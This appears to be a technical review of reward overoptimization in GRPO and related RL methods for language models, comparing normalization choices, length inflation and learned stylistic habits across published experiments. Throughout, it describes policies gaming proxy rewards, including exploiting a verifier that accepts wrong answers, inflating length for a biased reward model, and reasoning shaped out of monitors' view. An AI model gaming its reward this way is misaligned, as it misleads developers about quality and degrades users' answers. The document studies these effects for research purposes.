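Under standard GRPO, the proxy reward can rise while the gold reward falls, even within a very short run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training against a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Each run used 20 rounds with 16 responses per round. In one setting, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern.

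At the start of those runs, 39% of responses were already wrong but accepted, so training only had to make an existing exploit more frequent. The proxy was a verifier, not a model of human preferences, and the experiment had no matching run without the division.

Li and colleagues made that comparison using the learned reward model Athene-RM-8B. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They sampled eight responses per prompt and trained the policy with either GRPO's usual advantages or the mean-centered ones. Both versions averaged the loss over tokens instead of over responses, so they did not differ in the factor $1/|y_i|$.

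GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. A third test, NoveltyBench, counted how many meaningfully different answers the model gave when asked the same question repeatedly.

| Measure | Before training | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
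| AlpacaEval win rate, unadjusted | 32.6% | 57.0% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Different answers on NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved every measure. Arena-Hard improved most, by 7 points, though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly (57.6–65.6% with the division and 64.6–70.8% without it). Both versions lost more than half of the starting model's variety.

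Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favored diverse responses. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 5.3 points with the first reward and 3.5 with the second. On Arena-Hard, removing it led to a gain of 6.6 points with the first and a loss of 0.9 with the second. The division had little effect in their math experiments, where a program checked the answers. This fits their view that the division causes problems by magnifying noise in the scores.

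These results favor mean-centering, but they don't show that the division caused overoptimization. Li and colleagues compared only the final quality of the two policies, both of which ended far above the starting model. The version with the division might have peaked earlier and started to decline, or it might have learned more slowly throughout. Telling these apart would require measuring proxy and gold rewards at several points in training. The training objective also includes a KL penalty, so unless its coefficient was zero, removing the division changed the penalty's strength relative to the reward.

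### GRPO beside algorithms with a critic

PPO produces much the same decline. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with PPO against proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The gold model, based on Llama3-8B, had labeled the proxies' training data. Without a KL penalty, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The penalty delayed the decline only while the policy stayed fairly close to its starting point.

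Dai and colleagues also found which responses the proxy scored less accurately. They trained the reward model to predict the next token in its own preference data, and called a response "unsupported" if it contained a token that this prediction ruled out. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. Ono likewise found that the proxy became less accurate under Dr. GRPO as the policy moved away from familiar text. This drift seems to be the common cause, and it happens with or without a critic.

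*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) has the closest thing to a direct comparison of GRPO and PPO. Its appendix reports runs of GRPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older algorithm that, like PPO, trains a critic. PPO without clipping is essentially A2C, so the results are also some evidence about PPO. The table covers the runs with unmodified reward model scores.

| Starting model | A2C | GRPO |
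|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | clear reward hacking and collapse | stable, with a mild late divergence between proxy reward and win rate |
| Gemma2-9B | less stable than GRPO | mild late hacking |
| Llama3.1-8B | no clear hacking | sustained hacking |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | stable, but little improvement | proxy reward and win rate both rise, to a win rate of about 84% |

GRPO was safer than PPO with both Gemma models and worse with Llama. With Qwen, neither algorithm showed sustained reward hacking, and GRPO learned far more. The starting model mattered at least as much as the algorithm, and results this mixed don't support a general claim that GRPO's group comparison makes a policy more or less prone to reward hacking than PPO's critic does.

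No published experiment appears to train PPO and GRPO against the same preference reward model under matched conditions while tracking KL, proxy reward and gold reward. A fair comparison would be difficult because PPO is sensitive to its settings. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two on math problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close to it with $\lambda$ at 1. In generalized advantage estimation, $\lambda$ controls how heavily the advantage relies on the critic's predictions about the rest of the response. At 1, the advantage is the reward actually received minus the critic's prediction. A reported win for GRPO may therefore reflect a poorly tuned critic.

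RLOO's results are indirect evidence about Dr. GRPO, since Lambert shows that the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor. In *Back to Basics* (2024), RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10.3 percentage points in simulated win rate on TL;DR. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, HH, it won by 14.5 points with a Pythia model and 32.1 with a Llama model. The win rates were consistent with the reward model's scores on the test prompts, so RLOO seems to have been the better optimizer in these runs. The runs probably ended before the proxy and gold rewards separated, so they provide little evidence about how either algorithm behaves after the gold reward peaks.

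### REINFORCE++, GRPO and RLOO on one reward model

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four algorithms without a critic on one Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on 20,000 prompts. The paper's own algorithm, also called REINFORCE++, samples one response per prompt and normalizes the advantages over the whole batch. ReMax, another of the four, subtracts the score of the response the policy writes when it always picks the most likely next token. Hu and colleagues scored the trained policies on an Arena-Hard chat benchmark.

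| Algorithm | Responses per prompt | Standard deviation used as divisor | Benchmark score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | batch | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | group | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | none | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 2 | none | 45.1 | 805 |

GRPO's proxy reward and KL both rose quickly during training. REINFORCE++ gained reward more steadily, with much less KL. Hu and colleagues take GRPO's rapid rise in KL as a sign that it was hacking the reward model.

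The benchmark scores don't support this. GRPO's policy drifted further but finished with the same quality, which Hu and colleagues call a statistical tie. Its quality might have peaked earlier and then declined, but they measured it only at the end. The policy's responses were about 3% longer, a small difference if it was using length to exploit the reward model.

Another, simpler explanation for GRPO's extra KL is that the two algorithms penalize KL differently. REINFORCE++ subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, using the $k_1$ estimator, while GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. Used this way, $k_3$ restrains newly likely tokens too weakly, so GRPO would tend to drift further in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at the same coefficient even if both algorithms normalized their advantages identically. They also differ in the number of responses per prompt.

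In Hu's comparison, RLOO, which doesn't divide by any standard deviation, scored 2.2 points below GRPO. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they removed the division. Their result is stronger evidence about the division because they changed nothing else, while the algorithms in Hu's comparison also differ in other ways. But Hu's result is still a reason not to treat Li's as settled.

Hu and colleagues have a second version of REINFORCE++ that would make a better comparison. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. On math problems that the model could solve by writing code, its average accuracy was 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. But a rule checked the answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

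### Equal steps, equal KL or equal proxy reward

Which of two algorithms has the higher gold reward can depend on the training step at which they are compared. Suppose both follow Gao's reinforcement learning curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, so that the gold reward peaks at a KL of about 20 nats, but one policy's KL grows by 0.1 nats per step and the other's by 0.4.

| Training step | Gold reward, slower policy | Gold reward, faster policy |
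|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.52 (at 5 nats) | 1.79 (at 20 nats) |
| 200 | 1.79 (at 20 nats) | 1.11 (at 80 nats) |

The two policies follow the same curve, so their gold scores are always equal at equal KL. At equal steps they differ: the faster policy has the higher gold score at step 50 and a much lower one at step 200. A researcher who measured only at step 200 might conclude that the faster algorithm is more prone to reward hacking, although lowering its learning rate could remove the difference.

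*REBEL* (2024) compares PPO with a method that trains the policy by regression on the difference in reward between two responses. On summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the regression method reached higher reward model scores than PPO during training, while PPO kept a lower KL. By the end of 8,000 updates, the two had similar scores and similar KL. A comparison at an earlier checkpoint would have shown a gap that partly reflected how fast each algorithm trained.

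Comparing algorithms at equal KL corrects for differences in how fast they move away from the reference policy. But it assumes that a given KL represents the same amount of optimization for every algorithm, and Gao's comparison of PPO with best-of-n contradicts this. KL can also increase through harmless changes of wording that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. A plot with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on its horizontal axis may also favor PPO, because PPO's penalty reduces that divergence, while GRPO's published penalty reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$.

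The choice of KL coefficient also affects the comparison. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares its method with PPO over a range of coefficients, so neither algorithm can win merely by having a more suitable one, and includes an AI judge's win rates. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) shows why it is useful to compare both final scores and scores at equal KL. Its method, which starts some generations from partial responses in the dataset, finished with a higher reward model score than PPO but also a slightly higher KL, so the gain might have come from drifting further from the reference policy. At equal KL, the method still had a higher proxy reward for most KL values, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries.

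A third way to compare policies is at equal proxy reward, to see how much real quality comes with a given score. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) found that policies' win rates by proxy reward correlated strongly with their win rates as judged by GPT-4, but matched them only after an adjustment for KL. In the same paper, DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, had a KL 25% higher than one version of the new algorithm at the same proxy reward. Two policies with equal proxy reward can therefore differ in both KL and quality.

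Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, condense a whole pair of curves into one number. With $x$ as the square root of the KL divergence, $f(x)$ as the gold reward curve and $g(x)$ as the proxy reward curve, they define the degree of overoptimization as

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ marks the end of the measured range. If the proxy tracks the gold reward perfectly, $\gamma$ is 0. They calculated it for 14 reward models on math problems, using best-of-n with up to 1,024 responses and correct answers as the gold standard. Reward models with a lower $\gamma$ generally led to better results when used for PPO, and $\gamma$ accounted for more than 70% of the variation.

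The same calculation could compare PPO and GRPO on one reward model, but KL's weakness as an axis would affect that comparison too. Kim and colleagues also caution that the choice of algorithm and its settings can change the results. In addition, $\gamma$ barely distinguishes between a proxy reward that rises faster than a slowly rising gold reward and one that rises while the gold reward falls, although the policy is getting worse only in the second case.

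The gold reward peaks at the same height whatever it is plotted against. On the smallest Pythia policy, SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and Dr. GRPO at 55.8%. But peak height doesn't measure how fast quality falls afterwards, which matters to anyone who can't check the gold reward often enough to stop training in time.

The best way to see the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards would be to plot gold reward against proxy reward for runs with and without it, using no KL penalty in either. If the division only changed the pace of training, the two curves would coincide. If it led the policy to learn small, unreliable preferences sooner, the run with the division would have lower gold reward at the same proxy reward.

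## Why do GRPO-trained chat models write longer answers?

Chat models often write longer answers as GRPO training goes on. This growth can have three causes, of which only the first is clearly reward hacking. First, the reward model may score long answers too highly. Second, GRPO divides each response's loss by its token count, which may penalize long, bad answers too little. Third, a model that reasons before answering may lengthen its reasoning, which isn't part of the reward model's input.

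### A reward model that overrates length

A reward model has a length bias if it scores longer responses higher at equal quality. Sound preference data can produce this bias if the better answers in it are usually longer. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites earlier work which found that much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer responses rather than better ones.

Models also learn to write longer answers easily under GRPO. The responses in a group nearly always differ in length, so a reward model biased toward length tends to score the longer ones higher from the first training step. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify even a slight bias, as with the warm opening line.

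In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured the growth in answer length in two Qwen3 chat models. They trained both for 400 steps against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, with groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The table gives lengths in tokens and includes GR³, their proposed remedy.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard length | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | AlpacaEval length |
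|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GRPO at least doubled answer length on both benchmarks. AI judges tend to favor long answers too, so AlpacaEval offers a length-controlled win rate. AlpacaEval fits a regression to the judge's choices to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The Arena-Hard scores here are not corrected for length.

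For the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the Arena-Hard score, which was not corrected for length, by 19 points and lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by 6 points. A judge that favors longer answers would produce this pattern, but the benchmarks also use different prompts, so the length correction may not explain the whole difference. The larger model improved on both measures, so its answers got somewhat better as well as longer.

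These runs nearly isolate the reward model's bias. The models answered without a separate reasoning stage, and the objective printed in the paper does not divide by response length. If the code matches that objective, neither of the other two causes applied.

### Dividing each response's loss by its length

GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens, so each token in response $i$ has a weight of $\hat{A}_i/|y_i|$. With an advantage of −1, the weight per token is −0.01 in a 100-token response and −0.001 in a 1,000-token response, so each token in the longer response is penalized a tenth as much.

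A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the ordinary policy gradient applies the full advantage to every token, however many there are. Dividing by length weakens the whole update for the longer response by a factor of ten, and the larger number of tokens doesn't make up for this.

Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, conclude that GRPO's division by response length favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. They compared the two algorithms by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length, curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. But it also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

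In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained on correct ones alone. This fits the idea that weak penalties on long wrong answers cause part of the growth in length.

Liu and colleagues found the same length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Comparing GRPO with PPO therefore shows little about the division's effect.

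Two replacements are common. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) says this removes the bias but makes the gradients noisier. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in it counts equally.

A rough calculation suggests that the division should not change average length much when the reward has nothing to do with length. Treat each response as a single action, and suppose an update multiplies its probability by about $1+\eta w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $w$ is the response's weight, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The average length then changes by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is a response's length. With $w = A/\ell$,

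$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\frac{A}{\ell},\,\ell\Big) = \mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{A}{\ell}\Big]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]\;\mathrm{Cov}\Big(A,\frac1\ell\Big)$$

because advantages average zero. If the advantage is unrelated to length, the last covariance is zero. Wrong answers get longer, correct ones get shorter, and the two effects cancel.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues that positive and negative contributions roughly balance in GRPO, so the length bias has no large effect. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The balance in GRPO is only approximate because updates change weights that all responses share. But if average length grows a lot, it's worth checking for a link between length and reward before attributing the growth to GRPO's division by response length.

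### When the reward model likes length

A length-biased reward model creates such a link. Suppose four equally good answers have 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens, and the reward model adds one point each time the length doubles. The table shows the weights per token, multiplied by 1,000. The last column uses the same advantages but divides each one by the group's average length of 375 tokens.

| Length | Score | Advantage | Weight per token, own length | Weight per token, common length |
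|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −1.34 | −13.4 | −3.6 |
| 200 | 2 | −0.45 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| 400 | 3 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 800 | 4 | 1.34 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

Answers get longer with or without the length division. Removing it therefore can't correct for a reward model biased toward length, because longer answers are already more likely to get positive advantages.

Dividing by answer length does change how the policy comes to write longer answers. With a common divisor, training pushes the 800-token answer up as hard per token as it pushes the 100-token answer down. GRPO divides by each answer's own length, which makes the push against the short answer eight times as strong per token as the push toward the long one. The policy therefore mostly learns to avoid short answers.

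GRPO's division by answer length weakens the push toward very long answers. In this example, the upward weight per token peaks at about 770 tokens. With the same mean and spread, a 1,600-token answer would score another point higher but get a weight of only 1.4. This slows the growth in length without capping it, because the mean score rises as the policy's answers lengthen, and the length at which the weight peaks rises with it.

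A good, concise answer does worst when the reward model favors long answers and GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. The reward model scores the answer below the group's mean, so its advantage is negative, and the division concentrates the penalty on a small number of tokens. If a rambling answer is bad enough to get a low score despite the reward model's bias, the division spreads the penalty over many tokens.

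### Reasoning that the reward model never reads

Many chat models write out their reasoning before the answer, and developers often show the reward model only the answer. GRPO applies the advantage to every token, so it reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring answer.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes answers getting longer during the training of a chat and reasoning model with 31.6 billion parameters. The training used a generative reward model, which generates written reasoning about two answers before scoring them. It gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6, which is used to break ties.

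With 16 responses per prompt, comparing every pair would take 120 judgments. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16. Each response therefore appears in two comparisons, once first and once second, and its base reward is the average of its two scores.

Responses quickly got longer when NVIDIA trained on this base reward alone. NVIDIA says this is different from reward hacking because most of the added length was in the reasoning, which isn't part of the reward model's input. It compares this to DeepSeek-R1, which also learned to reason for longer to get more reward, but notes that chat prompts rarely need that much reasoning.

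If the reward model isn't given the reasoning, it can't reward that reasoning for looking thorough. But longer reasoning could still help a policy infer which answers the reward model scores highly, and so produce answers that score higher without being better. That would be reward hacking, and it could be detected only with a gold reward.

To control length, NVIDIA first ranks each response's reasoning length $\ell_i$ between the shortest and longest in its group, then subtracts the group's average:

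$$w_i = 1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_i = w_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N w_j$$

where $N$ is the number of responses. It does the same for the length of the answer, and adds both terms to the base reward:

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

The response with the shortest reasoning earns an extra 0.5 if its base reward reaches the 80th percentile of its group, and the one with the shortest answer can earn the same bonus. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

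Apart from these bonuses, length can lower a response's score by at most one point on the five-point scale. Subtracting the average has no effect on the advantages, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean. Dividing by $\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}$ matters more because it removes the scale of the length differences, as GRPO's own normalization does for rewards. The penalty is therefore half a point larger for the longest reasoning in a group than for the shortest, whether the difference is 100 tokens or 10,000.

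If the base rewards are also tied, GRPO magnifies the length term. For example, if four responses have equal base rewards, equally long answers, and reasoning of 500, 510, 520 and 600 tokens, their advantages without the bonuses are 0.82, 0.57, 0.32 and −1.70. A smaller length coefficient wouldn't help, as with the prediction reward in the ALFWorld runs. *APR* (2026), which trims redundant reasoning, uses DAPO instead of GRPO for this reason, so that more of the variation comes from correctness than from length. NVIDIA's judge scores each response in two separate comparisons, so complete ties among 16 responses should be rare.

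In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* reported a similar problem in a small model for voice assistants and game characters. This time the answers grew considerably along with the reasoning, so growth in unread text can't be the whole explanation. NVIDIA trained the model on a mixture of tasks, only some of which used the generative reward model, and doesn't say which tasks caused the growth.

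NVIDIA raised the length penalties on both parts of the response. It also turned off overlong filtering, which excludes responses that hit the token limit from the update, so the policy isn't penalized for them. These measures reduced verbosity, but NVIDIA got better accuracy by alternately tightening and loosening them during training, and verbosity stayed lower. On average, the finished model used fewer tokens than the Gemma model it started from and scored higher across 21 benchmarks. NVIDIA published no run with a constant penalty for comparison, so it's hard to know how much the cycling contributed.

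### Rescaling the reward instead of subtracting a penalty

Li, Lou and colleagues argue that nobody should add a length term to the reward, which is what NVIDIA does. If the reward is $R+\lambda S$, where $S$ is higher for shorter responses, the policy can always increase its reward by writing less, even if the answer gets worse. In their runs, additive penalties quickly shortened responses and lowered the task reward at every $\lambda$ they tried.

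Their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR³, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat R_i = R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is. Writing $S$ for the factor and $\mu$ for a group average, they split the centered reward into

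$$RS-\mathbb{E}[RS] = R\,(S-\mu_S)+\mu_S\,(R-\mu_R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)$$

The first term shows that length counts in proportion to the reward. With an additive penalty, it counts equally for good and bad answers.

The method needs non-negative rewards because it would otherwise favor longer answers among those with negative scores. With $\alpha = 0.33$, for example, a raw score of −4 becomes −3.0 for a response of average length and −2.4 for one twice as long. Raw reward model scores are often negative, and their offset is arbitrary, so Li, Lou and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response and squash the difference into the range from 0 to 1.

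In the chat experiments, GR³ matched or beat GRPO's scores with answers about half as long. After GR³ training, the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training.

The $\alpha$ for these runs was only 0.00133, so a response of twice the average length lost about 0.13% of its reward compared with one of average length. The squashing probably explains why such a small penalty worked. Suppose the longer response's raw score is 1 point above the reference and the shorter one's is equal to it. The squashed scores are 0.73 and 0.50, and the length factor is negligible. Late in training, the raw scores might be 8 and 7 points above the reference, which gives squashed scores of 0.9997 and 0.9991. The length factor now outweighs this gap, so the shorter response gets a slightly higher reward, and GRPO's normalization magnifies the difference.

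This would explain why responses first grew and then shrank in their training curves. Li, Lou and colleagues attribute this to the reward-dependent weighting, but that weight only rises from 0.5 to 1 as a policy goes from matching the reference to far surpassing it. Over the same range, the gap between the two squashed scores shrinks by a factor of about 400.

GR³ also handles ties poorly. The paper proves that when nearly all the responses in a group share the top reward, some of them must get negative advantages, however small $\alpha$ is. To reduce this problem, the researchers discard groups in which every response earns the maximum. They also choose the largest $\alpha$ at which a top-scoring response of average length almost never gets a negative advantage.

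They found worse problems with an existing penalty that divides length differences by the standard deviation of the group's lengths. On easy problems, where a model's answers have nearly the same length, the penalty for a few extra tokens is large. At one setting, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO, and the average response had only 1,265 tokens. On the much harder AIME problems, responses still exceeded 10,000 tokens.

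The case against additive penalties is less settled than the paper suggests. Training collapsed when Li, Lou and colleagues tried the penalty from Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, but NVIDIA used a similar formula with no reported loss of accuracy. The rewards may explain the difference. Right-or-wrong math rewards often tie, and the update then depends only on length, whereas NVIDIA's judge gives finer scores and NVIDIA gives extra bonuses only to good answers.

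### When longer answers are better

Longer answers alone don't show that a model is exploiting its reward model. Wang (2025) trained Qwen2.5 chat models with GRPO and with a new method, GIFT, which standardizes the reward and the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ within each group, then trains the policy to make the two standardized values match. GIFT's answers were much longer than GRPO's, but they won more often even after correcting for length.

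| Model | AlpacaEval length, tokens | Win rate, uncorrected | Win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 1,989 | 29.05 | 30.81 |
| 7B, GRPO | 2,203 | 38.25 | 35.33 |
| 7B, GIFT | 4,291 | 72.43 | 48.77 |
| 32B before training | 1,754 | 35.76 | 43.49 |
| 32B, GRPO | 2,369 | 60.77 | 53.13 |
| 32B, GIFT | 3,327 | 78.53 | 61.43 |

Length still accounts for much of GIFT's apparent success. At 7 billion parameters, GIFT leads GRPO by 34 points before correcting for length and by 13 after. That gain didn't carry over to Arena-Hard with a correction for style, where GIFT scored 3.0 and GRPO 3.2. At 32 billion parameters, GIFT scored 15.3 on the same test and GRPO 7.7.

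Wang tried to offset the reward model's length bias by dividing each score by the square root of the response's length. But GIFT sums the log-ratio over all tokens, and Wang acknowledges that this implicitly favors longer responses. Dividing the score also favors longer responses when the score is negative, because it moves the score closer to zero. A score of −8 becomes −0.8 at 100 tokens and −0.4 at 400.

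A length-controlled win rate is an estimate from a regression. When nearly all of a model's answers are about twice as long as its opponent's, there are few equal-length comparisons to check that regression against. The correction also treats any statistical effect of length as bias, so it can penalize an answer that is longer because it covers more. GIFT's 13-point lead is decent evidence of better answers, but the 7-billion-parameter result would be more convincing if it also held on Arena-Hard.

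### Telling verbosity from useful length

Verbosity is text that could be cut without lowering the gold reward. One way to measure it is to train several policies that differ only in how strongly training discourages length, then plot quality against length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports this experiment for math and code with three models of up to 4 billion parameters. In many settings, accuracy rose with length to a peak, then leveled off or fell. The largest model solved 24.7% of the AIME 2024 problems with about 6,600 tokens per response. Without a length penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens per response and solved 19.5%.

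As outputs grew longer past the peak, the most common answer to a problem was correct more often, even where a single sample was no more reliable, or was less reliable. Nohara and colleagues explain that the samples varied more, but around an increasingly accurate center. Someone who reads one answer would want the policy with shorter outputs, while someone who takes a majority vote over many might want the one with longer outputs.

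The GR³ runs provide a version of this test for chat, with two data points. A policy that used half as many tokens as GRPO's did at least as well on both benchmarks, so about half of what GRPO's policy wrote was verbosity by the judges' standards.

NVIDIA built a benchmark for Bolt that compares the length of each answer, excluding its reasoning, to the length of an answer written by a person. An AI judge scores quality separately. The human-written answer gives an outside standard for length, which a comparison within a group can't provide when all the responses are bloated. But NVIDIA reports the average of the two scores, so a shorter answer can offset lower quality, just as it can under an additive penalty. Reporting the two scores separately would avoid this.

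Logging the lengths of reasoning and answers separately during training also helps identify the cause. If only the reasoning grows, the reward model isn't directly rewarding the length. If the answers grow, a researcher can have another model shorten them without removing any content, then score both versions. If the shorter version gets a lower proxy reward but the same gold reward, that is direct evidence of length bias.

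## What other habits does a reward model teach?

Policies trained with GRPO also pick up stock openings, favorite themes and set ways of asking questions. Many of these habits are harmless in a single response and become a problem only when they appear in most responses.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tracks such habits on two tasks. In the first, the policy writes a counselor's next reply in a text conversation, and the reward model is a private Bradley-Terry model trained on about 30,000 examples drawn from clinical psychologists' annotations. In the second, the policy writes short stories for the Reddit prompts in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), and the reward model is trained on human preferences between stories.

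Both policies started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a finished chat model, and trained for 200 steps with groups of 16 and mean-centered advantages. The gold reward for counseling was the benchmark from *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon et al., 2025), in which the policy talks with a simulated patient and an AI judge rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The gold reward for stories was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which an AI judge scores 96 stories and the average is converted to a 100-point scale.

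The table includes Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues' proposed remedy, which subtracts penalties from the reward model's score. The last column shows the reward model's score averaged over steps 150 to 200.

| Task and training reward | Gold reward, best checkpoint | Gold reward, step 200 | Reward model score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
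| Counseling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the proxy reward kept rising on both tasks while the gold reward peaked and then fell. Like Ono's experiments, these runs show that mean-centering doesn't prevent overoptimization. There were no matching runs with the division, so the results can't show whether it would have made the gold reward fall faster.

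The counseling result looks fairly solid. Pombal and colleagues found that their AI judge's rankings correlated with those of four psychologists about as well as the psychologists' rankings correlated with one another. Baldo and colleagues used a different judge, GLM 5.2, but ratings of the same conversations by two other models also showed a decline. The story scores come only from GLM 5.2.

### The habits

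In counseling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt asked for.

The counseling habits also appeared together. In one test conversation, a person worried about a grandfather's health writes that prayer is all they can do. The policy trained on the reward model alone opens its reply with "Okay, I hear you", lists the person's troubles back to them, and offers to change the subject or carry on. The Dynalize policy replies with one sentence welcoming the prayer and a question about what the person is praying for.

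Baldo and colleagues checked the first policy's replies for 20 habits they had identified during the Dynalize run. More than 90% of the replies had at least one, and the average reply had over four, almost three times as many as at the start of training. Because the list came from a different run, these habits are unlikely to be accidents of one policy's training.

About half of the fall in the MindEval score came from one criterion, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Its score dropped from 3.29 at the peak to an average of 2.52 late in training. The other four criteria, including clinical competence, each fell by 0.12 to 0.25 points.

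Habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. The share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the story prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning comes before a high-scoring story, and naming the forum may have helped the policy write such stories, since the reward model learned from comparisons of Reddit stories. Developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would therefore be reading text that the reward model had indirectly shaped.

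### Why a harmless habit becomes a fault

Opening a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when the policy does it too often, and a reward model that scores one response at a time has no information about how often that happens. GRPO's group comparison doesn't supply this information either, because a standard GRPO reward scores each response in isolation (*Creative Priming*, 2026).

Suppose the reward model adds $b$ points to responses that open with "Okay", a share $p$ of the group opens that way, and the responses are otherwise equal. The mean-centered advantage is $b(1-p)$ for responses with the habit and $-bp$ for the rest. The advantage of responses with the habit shrinks as the habit spreads but never becomes negative. Once all 16 responses open with "Okay", the bonus cancels out of the advantages, so training neither strengthens nor weakens the habit, and it stays.

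Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards would eliminate the last exceptions to the habit faster. If the habit adds $b$ to the reward and 15 of 16 responses have it, the remaining response gets an advantage of $-0.94b$ without the division and $-3.87$ with it, however small $b$ is.

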